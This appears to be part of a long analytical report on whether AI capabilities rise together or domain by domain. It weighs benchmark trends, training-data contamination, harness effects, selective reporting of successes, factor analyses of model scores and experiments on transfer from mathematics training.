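A forecaster who redraws the trend line after every leap will rarely be surprised, and will eventually forget how wrong the older forecasts were. Defenders of this view can fairly reply that the arrival of reasoning models was the kind of departure they count as news, and that Epoch's method detected it. But they cannot use the new line to claim that they had expected everything since 2024.

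Epoch's fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where laboratories have worked hard and computers can check answers. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures. A forecaster who uses the ECI to predict Astra's performance in law is assuming that AI performance in law has improved as quickly as the index.

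### What an expected result can still show

A result on the trend can still be evidence if some people had reason to expect something else. After Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, no model in Epoch's data from the next two months scored higher. Suppose someone then gave a 75% chance that the trend would continue and a 25% chance that progress was stalling. Suppose they also gave a score within Epoch's interval a 90% probability if the trend continued and 30% if progress was stalling. Astra's 167, which fell within that interval, should have raised their estimate that the trend would continue from 75% to 90%.

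A correct forecast of the next ECI score would have done little to decide between shared and separate abilities. A steady rise in the ECI could come from one common ability that improves every year, as in the shared-ability model, or from laboratories adding data and training for more domains at a steady rate, as in the domain-by-domain model. Both can produce a rise of 14 points a year, so a forecaster can predict the next score correctly without knowing which is responsible.

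## Was the task unfamiliar, and was the model unprepared?

A success can help decide between the shared-ability model (S) and the domain-by-domain model (D) only if the AI had no special preparation for the task, because a well-prepared AI may succeed under either hypothesis. Five problems can undermine a claim of unprepared success. The training data may have included the test item. It may have included near-copies of the item. The developers may have trained the AI on many tasks of the same type. People may have supplied hints or built a harness that did part of the work. The success may be the only announced result from many attempts.

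Outsiders can rarely check these possibilities for the strongest models, because companies keep the training data private. The most direct evidence comes from smaller models whose training data is public.

### Copies and near-copies in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured it in Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger collection from the earlier stages. Software picked out the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they posed the same task. They checked 190 of these judgements by hand.

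Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported its model's results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error. Near-copies, which pose the same task in different words, were even more common. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The usual filters look mainly for matching text, so they miss most near-copies. Together, all the filters the researchers tried removed only 11% of the near-copies for CodeForces and less than 1% of those for MBPP.

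To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark | Extra training | Score on the copied half | Score on the other half | Score on the related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
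| | Near-copies (three versions) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Near-copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on near-copies of half of the MuSR items raised the score on the other half by at least 20 points, while the score on a related set of detective stories hardly changed. A model can therefore have practised for a benchmark even when a particular item is new to it. But Olmo 3's score on the detective stories was close to the 24% expected from guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on near-copies of MBPP items also raised the score on a different programming benchmark by almost 12 points. Training on near-copies of the ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the scores.

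The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of four near-copies of each item per 10,000 training examples, which they estimated from Olmo 3's own data. Three small models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half of MuSR than they did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of this difference came from a drop in its score during clean training. An effect of this size could easily change which of two models ranks higher. It is much too small to explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% for Astra's predecessor to 62.7% for Astra, but deliberate practice could have a larger effect than accidental copies.

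### Practice on the type of task

Developers can prepare a model thoroughly without seeing any test items. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do this for the older ARC puzzles. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. Developers can repeat this until they have millions of puzzles, and most hidden test puzzles will then resemble one the model has practised.

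The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers.

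The slip is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material. It is weaker evidence that the model practised on a massive scale, because it could also have learned the colours from the public puzzles and people's discussions of them. Some developers do generate practice puzzles. A team from NVIDIA openly used them in the ARC Prize 2025 contest, which it won with a small model that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

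Chollet was aware of the same shortcut for ARC-AGI-3. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that solving the games the right way meant doing so "without training on millions of games". To prevent the shortcut, the designers kept most of the games private and gave the private games rules that overlap little with those of the public ones. For ARC-AGI-2, they had published about ten puzzles for every private one.

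*Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, reports that models whose training data predates the games' release have scored at most 30% under the official basic harness. A model with later training data could have practised on the published games, and its developers could also have built imitations. Astra came out about six months after the games, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data. But imitation games would mostly have given Astra practice at exploring and inferring rules, because their makers did not know the rules of the private games. Whether that practice counts as preparation for one benchmark or as a broadly useful skill depends on how far it transfers to other tasks.

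The Olympiad models of July 2025 also had some preparation. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had trained its version of Gemini with more data on theorem proving and problem solving, and had given it a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The model's instructions also included general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his company's team had done very little work specific to the Olympiad, but he did not describe that work.

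The contest problems were new, so the models could not have memorised their official solutions, but at least one of the two models was well prepared for that type of problem. Human contestants also study old problems and learn standard tricks, so this preparation doesn't make it unfair to compare the model with them. But it weakens the medal as evidence about fields in which the model had no such preparation.

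### How hidden preparation weakens the evidence

In the worked example near the beginning, success had a probability of 30% under S and 5% under D, which gave a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that the developers prepared the model without saying so, and that a prepared model has a 30% chance of success under either hypothesis. Then

**P(success | S) = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.30**

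**P(success | D) = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15**

The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, so an undecided person who hears of the success should give S a probability of 67% instead of 86%. Other probabilities of hidden preparation give the following results.

| Chance of hidden preparation | Likelihood ratio | Belief in S, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 86% |
| 10% | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 3 | 75% |
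| 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 10% chance that the model was prepared lowers the ratio by a third. By the same arithmetic, disclosure is valuable because an independent check of the training data that cut the chance from 40% to 10% would double the ratio.

The success is also evidence about whether the model was prepared. Someone certain of D should raise the chance of hidden preparation from 40% to 80%, because if D is true, an unprepared model would probably have failed. Someone certain of S should leave it at 40%, and someone undecided should raise it to 53%. So people who agreed on this chance before the test can disagree afterwards without anyone having made a mistake. But if a believer in D infers preparation from the success alone, that inference is not new evidence for D.

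### Hints and hand-built harnesses

ARC Prize commissioned a test of how much a harness can contribute. Outside researchers built harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, before they had access to the other public games. One team from Duke University let the model write and run Python code to search the record of its past moves. With this harness, a model solved all three games in about as many actions as people take.

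ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness and 0% without one. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that success on games that people have engineered a harness for does not carry over to unseen games. The Decoder described these results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

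However, TR87 is not one of the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the basis for the harnesses. If the Duke team had not seen it, the 97.1% shows that their harness carried over to at least one new game. Only two of 14 people finished BP35, so the contrast between the two games may be due as much to difficulty as to unfamiliarity. More clearly, the results show that a score of 0% can hide a good deal of ability, since Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grids and play TR87 well once it had a better way to use its own history.

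Zeng, Wang and colleagues report an even larger effect in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games. The team used Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and kept the higher score. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The team concludes that current models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge.

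ARC Prize does not count scores on the public games as progress towards AGI. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Schema's result is far better evidence of ability than a replay would be, because advice to write down a theory and test it contains no facts about any particular game. But people chose that strategy, and the model might not have chosen it unaided. Because the games are public, people could also have adjusted the harness to suit them. A run on the private games would show how much of Schema's 99% depends on such adjustments.

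### Successes without the failures

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most evidence about AI in mathematical research does not come from controlled conditions. One of his complaints was that people announce successes but not failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

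On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems. The company did not disclose how many. The choice of problems may have mattered as much as the model. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who said that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions. But knowing that a problem has been solved is a useful hint to anyone who tries it afterwards.

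Suppose a company tries 20 tasks and announces only that it succeeded on at least one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this is about 64% even under D, as in the earlier example of 20 benchmarks, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.6. If each task also has a 40% risk of hidden preparation, the ratio is only 1.04, and the announcement is almost no evidence for S.

Independence is a more reasonable assumption under D than under S. If abilities are shared, a model that fails at one task is more likely to fail at the others. In the extreme case, it would succeed at all 20 or at none, so the chance of at least one success under S would still be 30%. The ratio would then be 0.30 / 0.64, or about 0.47, and the announcement would favour D.

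Knowing the number of failures can change the conclusion completely. Even with independent attempts, exactly one success in 20 has a likelihood ratio of

**6 × (0.70 / 0.95)¹⁹ ≈ 0.018**

An undecided person should then give S a probability of less than 2%. Three successes in 20 would give a ratio of about 1.2, and six would give more than 600. Someone who hears only that the model succeeded cannot tell which case applies.

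### Private tests and tasks written after training

Private test sets are the most common safeguard. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the ARC-AGI-3 games, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that laboratories could train on the private games if they leaked. ARC Prize guards its contest games especially closely. The semi-private games, which it uses to test commercial models, carry a small risk of leaking because each game passes through the servers of the company whose model is being tested. The experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggests that secrecy does little to prevent practice on the same type of task. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore recommends that designers make private tasks different in kind from anything they publish.

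Designers can also write the tasks after the model has finished training. The training data then can't contain exact copies of the tasks, but it may contain near-copies, because people often reuse old ideas without knowing it. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published, so the organisers know that the problems are solvable and roughly how hard they are. In the second round, they tested four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Because the organisers chose the problems and ran the systems themselves, no company could hide its failures. But this takes a lot of work. Thirty referees had to review 39 submissions, and referees must also grade the answers of any new system.

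Spiesberger and colleagues suggest testing every model on a second benchmark from the same field, on which it already scores well above chance. If a model improves greatly on one benchmark and not at all on the other, the gain is probably narrow. This test takes little effort and detects several kinds of preparation, though it cannot identify which kind occurred.

### Open problems with no known solution

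A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but someone has to check that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about.

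Bloom later helped Epoch AI build a more careful test, the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, by choosing 68 open problems from his site that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a computer can check the answer. It may try each problem only once, without internet access, and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

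In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra brought its total to five solved problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried them, but two others only once in three attempts. An announcement of just the five solved problems would have been accurate but would have left out the other 63. Epoch published the whole list and its own failures, so readers can judge the success rate.

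By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), no model Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, when none of the solutions existed yet. For later models, Epoch can leave out problems solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

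These precautions ensure that the solutions are new, but they do not make the type of task unfamiliar. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, and Lean provides the clear verdicts that reinforcement learning needs. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that even a famous open problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, had been studied in many papers.

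Astra's two solutions are therefore strong evidence that it can do more in mathematics than repeat published proofs, but much weaker evidence for S over D. Someone who believes D would also expect a system with so much mathematical training to solve a few open problems eventually, without getting any better at law or management. Epoch does not claim that the benchmark represents even all of mathematics, though it expects scores to rise somewhat in line with general mathematical ability.

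The 66 failures in the official run need similar care, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. Writing an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to the unit distance problem in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the solution relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

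## Do abilities rise together across models?

A model's success on an unfamiliar task, even with no hidden preparation, is evidence only that it can solve that task. Expecting it to do well on other tasks requires evidence that models that do unexpectedly well on one test also do so on others. Researchers look for this evidence in tables of benchmark scores, using methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

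In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. The figure is usually higher for AI models, partly because newer and larger models do better at almost everything.

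### How to extract a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The researcher puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A score of +2 then means 2 SDs above the models' average on that test. Next, the researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. If every correlation is positive, a single dimension may summarise the table well.

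The simplest factor model is

**z = λg + e**

Here z is a model's standardised score on a test, and g is the model's position on the general factor. The loading λ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e is the part of the score specific to this model on this test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The average squared loading is the share of variation in scores that the factor accounts for.

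Many studies use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The first component resembles a general factor but also absorbs some variation specific to single tests. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variation is

**1/K + (1 − 1/K) × r**

Four unrelated tests therefore give a share of 25%, and two give 50%, so percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are not directly comparable. To decide how many dimensions are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

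### Why one dimension need not be one ability

Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, which is a statistical regularity, from the claim that a single ability causes it. Psychologists have known since Godfrey Thomson's 1916 work that the regularity can arise without such an ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and every test draws on a random 80 of them. Two tests share 64 skills on average, so their scores correlate at 64/80, or 0.8. An analyst would find a strong general factor even though none of the skills is general. This is a statistical version of the toolbox form of the domain-by-domain model (D).

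Scores may also rise together because of a cause outside the model. A company that doubles its training budget can buy more data for law, medicine and programming at once, so its models will improve in all three even if competence in each is entirely separate. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A general factor in raw scores is therefore likely under both D and the shared-ability model (S), so finding one does little to show which is right.

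A dimension can be useful for prediction even if no single ability underlies it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from simpler benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to results from weaker models. Such predictions work as long as abilities are related in the new model as they were in the old ones. A surprising success on an unfamiliar task puts that assumption in doubt.

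### Studies from 2023 and 2024

The first study of language models, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the factor model fitted the data less well than social scientists usually accept, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few language models.

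Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The first principal component of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was close to a plain average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

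Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Krakauer reports that they concluded the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence. The factor resembled acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems. If they are right, the best-known general factor from this period has little bearing on unfamiliar tasks, because the tests behind it mostly measured acquired knowledge.

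### Date and size

Later models score higher on nearly everything. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and overall capability across 757 models. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on five common benchmarks. Larger models also score higher. Within each model family that Ruan and colleagues studied, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

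Suppose that date and size account for a share t of the variation on each of two tests, and that the remainders, or departures, correlate at ρ. If date and size affect both tests in the same way, then

**raw correlation = t + (1 − t) × ρ**

With t at 0.7, two tests correlate at 0.7 even if the departures are unrelated, so there can be a strong general factor even when surprises on one test never carry over to another. The raw correlation is useful to someone who knows only one of a model's scores. But anyone who followed the news about GPT-6 Astra already knew that it was a large new model from a leading company, and so expected good scores. For them, Astra's success can add evidence about its other abilities only to the extent that it exceeded this expectation, and only if departures correlate across tests.

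Suppose a model scores 2 SDs above average on one test. If the raw scores on two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the best estimate for the second test is 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44 SDs above average. Now suppose the model scores 2 SDs above what its date and size predict, and the departures from prediction have loadings of only 0.4 on both tests. The best estimate for the second test is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 2, or 0.32 SDs above the prediction. These SDs are also smaller. If date and size account for 60% of the variation in raw scores, each is only 0.63 of a raw-score SD, so the expected gain is about 0.2 raw-score SDs.

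### How strongly departures correlate

The loadings of 0.4 are invented, but two studies give measured values. Kearns used results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice reasoning tasks. He fitted a curve predicting each task's score from the model's number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. Krakauer did the same using release date instead of number of parameters, for 19 models that had results on all five of his benchmarks.

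| Source | Models | Removed | Average correlation before | Average correlation of departures | Expected departure on a second test, after 2 SDs on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | – | Date and size | – | 0.16 | 0.32 SDs |
| Kearns | 4,395 | Size | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.96 SDs |
| Krakauer | 19 | Date | About 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.42 SDs |

Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.82 before removing the trend, but for a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks in question, the first component's 90% share implies an average correlation of about 0.88. The formula above gives the same figure if date accounts for 60% of the variation.

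Both measured correlations are far above 0.16. On this evidence, a model that beats expectations on one test should also beat them on others, by roughly half to three-quarters as many SDs. This is good evidence against the extreme version of D. It fits S and the toolbox version about equally well, since both predict that departures from expectation will correlate.

The true values for a model like Astra are probably lower. Kearns controlled for size but not date, and newer models tend to be better at everything than older ones of the same size. Krakauer controlled only for date, and companies often release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones. In each study, some of the apparent departure could have been predicted from the variable left in. Kearns's sample of 4,395 models is also less impressive than it seems, because it includes nearly all the models on a leaderboard. Ilić and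 Gignac had removed more than four in five models from a similar leaderboard as redundant.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a test on current commercial models. It uses July 2026 data from 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so the sample is too small to show how much the adjustment matters. Parallel analysis retained exactly one factor both before and after the adjustment.

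On a subset of 58 models whose training compute is known, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, and adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3, so the first factor remained large either way. These shares don't measure how strongly two individual departures correlate, but another of Zhu's tests gives a rough idea. Release timing and scale predicted 46% of the variation in the work-related scores, while a plain average of the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77%. The other scores thus explain more than half of the variation that timing and scale do not. However, one surprising result is much less informative than 11 scores. Part of the gain may also still be due to size, because most companies keep their models' sizes secret.

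### Neighbouring and distant abilities

The averages include pairs of tests with very different correlations. After Krakauer removed the date trend, models' departures from it on school arithmetic and on writing short programs correlated at 0.90, and those on competition mathematics and on graduate-level science at 0.86. Between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, the correlation was only 0.47. A departure of 2 SDs in arithmetic would therefore predict one of 1.8 SDs in programming but only 0.94 SDs in science. Correlations between raw scores in Kearns's data vary even more. Two tasks that involve looking up facts in a list correlate at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlate at 0.11.

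Zhu found similar groups by extracting three factors, although parallel analysis had supported only one. The first covered work and tool use, the second academic knowledge, and the third physics and hard reasoning. The three factors together explained 81% of the variation in work-related scores, compared with 77% for a plain average of the other benchmarks. Only linear methods showed this improvement, and methods based on decision trees did worse with the three factors than with the average. The linear methods still fitted best, and they did slightly better on most of the other benchmarks too. One index captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all.

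None of these batteries includes a task like the games in ARC-AGI-3, where a player must discover the rules and the goal. Nobody has measured how departures on such games correlate with departures in law or management. The figures from 0.47 to 0.90 come from tests with short questions and checkable answers. These tests are more like one another than like running a project.

### Whether size explains the general factor

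Kearns goes further, claiming that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When Kearns put the scores on an S-shaped scale and added model size as a cause of ability, that factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

But another of Kearns's analyses used the new scale without adding size and produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale was evidently enough to break up the factor. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor. When Zhu applied a similar change of scale to other data, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. The apparent dominance of a general factor depends heavily on how the analyst measures scores, so a claim that abilities are shared or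 separate should not rest on the factor's share alone.

### After reasoning models arrived

A general factor could also weaken as laboratories specialise. Krakauer argues that this has begun. He divided models into four periods and ran a separate analysis of four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
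| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

The last group has only four models, so its 64% provides almost no evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any real relationship between the tests, one shuffle in 20 still gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models, high shares arise by chance even more often. The 64% could therefore come from completely unrelated tests, or from a strong factor that happens to look weak in this sample. Krakauer calls the change suggestive and says more data are needed to confirm it.

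Old benchmarks can produce the same pattern. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these tests. When nearly every model scores 95%, the small differences between them are mostly noise and no longer correlate across tests.

His comparison of the second and third periods on five benchmarks is better, because the models in each period came out within about a year of one another, so the trend matters less. The share fell from 92% to 77%. With seven models in each group, this drop could still easily be chance. For example, a single correlation of 0.72 in a sample of seven has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. In Zhu's larger sample, from well after reasoning models arrived, the first component explained 79% of the variation across 12 benchmarks. The general factor has not disappeared, though it looks stronger in Zhu's sample than it would among models from a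 single month, because the sample mixes old and new models.

Krakauer also sees trade-offs beneath the general factor, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another. After he subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. That average is not evidence of trade-offs, because subtraction alone would produce a similar one. If five tests depend equally on a common dimension and are otherwise unrelated, removing that dimension leaves an average correlation of −1/4. Only the differences from the average are informative, and they show the same pairs as before, arithmetic with programming and mathematics with science.

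### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

Astra's launch in September 2026 was a small natural experiment. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If departures from expected scores correlate strongly across benchmarks, Astra should also have scored well above expectations on broad indices.

Astra improved broadly over Sol, as expected of a new flagship model. It gained about 6 points on both the ECI and, by Artificial Analysis's own figures, the Intelligence Index. Its ECI score was a record but only 1.7 points above the trend. That is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of about 2.7 points implied by the width of Epoch's forecast interval.

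Whether 0.6 is large depends on how surprising the leap in the games was. Suppose that departures are related either strongly, with Krakauer's correlation of 0.71, or weakly, with loadings of 0.4, and that the ECI accurately measures the common part of Astra's departures.

| Size of the leap on ARC-AGI-3 | Expected ECI departure if strongly related | Expected ECI departure if weakly related | An observed departure of 0.6 SDs favours |
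|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 0.8 SDs | 0.4 SDs | Strong relation, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 SDs | 1.7 SDs | 0.8 SDs | Weak relation, by about 4 to 1 |

Nobody can say which row is right, because ARC-AGI-3 was six months old, few models had scored much above zero, and there was no established trend from which to measure a departure. Astra's result also depends heavily on the harness. Even the ratio of 4 to 1 would mostly show that this benchmark has little in common with the others, not that abilities in general are separate. One model cannot show how departures correlate, just as one person's height and weight cannot show how the two are related. A real test would use twenty flagship models, with a forecast for each model on every benchmark made before its release.

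The case is more useful for predicting Astra's own performance. Suppose departures from trend have a loading of 0.7 on every test. A score 2 SDs above trend on one test then predicts a score 0.98 SDs above trend on the next, if nothing else is known. If the model scored exactly on trend on five other tests, the estimate falls to 0.28. Observers have many results for Astra, which together predict its performance on a similar test far better than the games do. The games could be more informative about a task that the usual benchmarks leave out, such as finding out how an undocumented program behaves.

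### Uneven abilities

Models can still have odd weaknesses when a general factor accounts for 70% or 80% of the variation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models, then gave leading models tests adapted from clinical psychology. In one test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening any box already known to be empty. People sometimes forget which boxes they have opened. When given a record of past moves, they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

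A weakness like this can come from how a test presents information, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability. Single runs can also be misleading. Over three identical runs on the easier picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38.

The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is a less controlled example. thezvi reports that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI. On a robotics benchmark called Ember-0 it scored 41%, against a previous best of 20%. Several users praised its mathematics, and one said it had finished a project he had worked on with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months. But most of the reactions thezvi collected were negative. He complained that the model solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out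 what the user wanted. The media and software company Every tried it on its staff's daily work, called it "a real step back for writing" and found that it stopped too early on large coding projects.

Such reports are weak evidence about how abilities are related. They come from people who chose to comment, and they disagree, since two other users praised the model's writing as clear. They also don't separate ability from behaviour. A model that stops early may be able to finish the job but have learned in training to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still had work to do on making the models "nice to work with", which suggests he sees the problem as one of behaviour.

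An uneven profile is compatible with S, the claim that abilities improve together. A model could be far better at mathematics than at writing and still improve at both with each version. A version that improved greatly at mathematics but got worse at writing would be stronger evidence against S, and Every's verdict implies that GPT-6.2 Astra is such a version. To confirm the decline in writing, readers would have to compare texts by Astra and its predecessor without knowing which model wrote them.

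## Does training on one kind of task improve others?

Experiments can show whether training in one domain improves performance in another, which correlations among models' scores cannot. Researchers train a base model on a single domain and test it before and after on domains that the training left out, counting any improvement on those domains as transfer.

The simplest control is the base model, but this comparison can mislead because almost any extra training may teach a model to finish its answers and put them where the scoring software reads them. A better control is a second copy of the model that goes through the same training with useless feedback.

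### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 math problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for each correct final answer. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only those that reached the right answer.

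| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both taught the model mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming and following instructions. One reason may be that reinforcement learning adjusts a model using its own attempts, while imitation pulls it towards another model's style. When asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model departed from the base model's most likely wording in 158 places, often to insert words such as "Wait". The model trained with reinforcement learning departed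 from it in 14 places.

The researchers summarise transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, they report 79.6% after reinforcement learning. But ACPBench accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain on these tests, because the base model scored only 10.7% on it. Without ACPBench, the same formula gives about 15%.

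### A partial rerun with a second model

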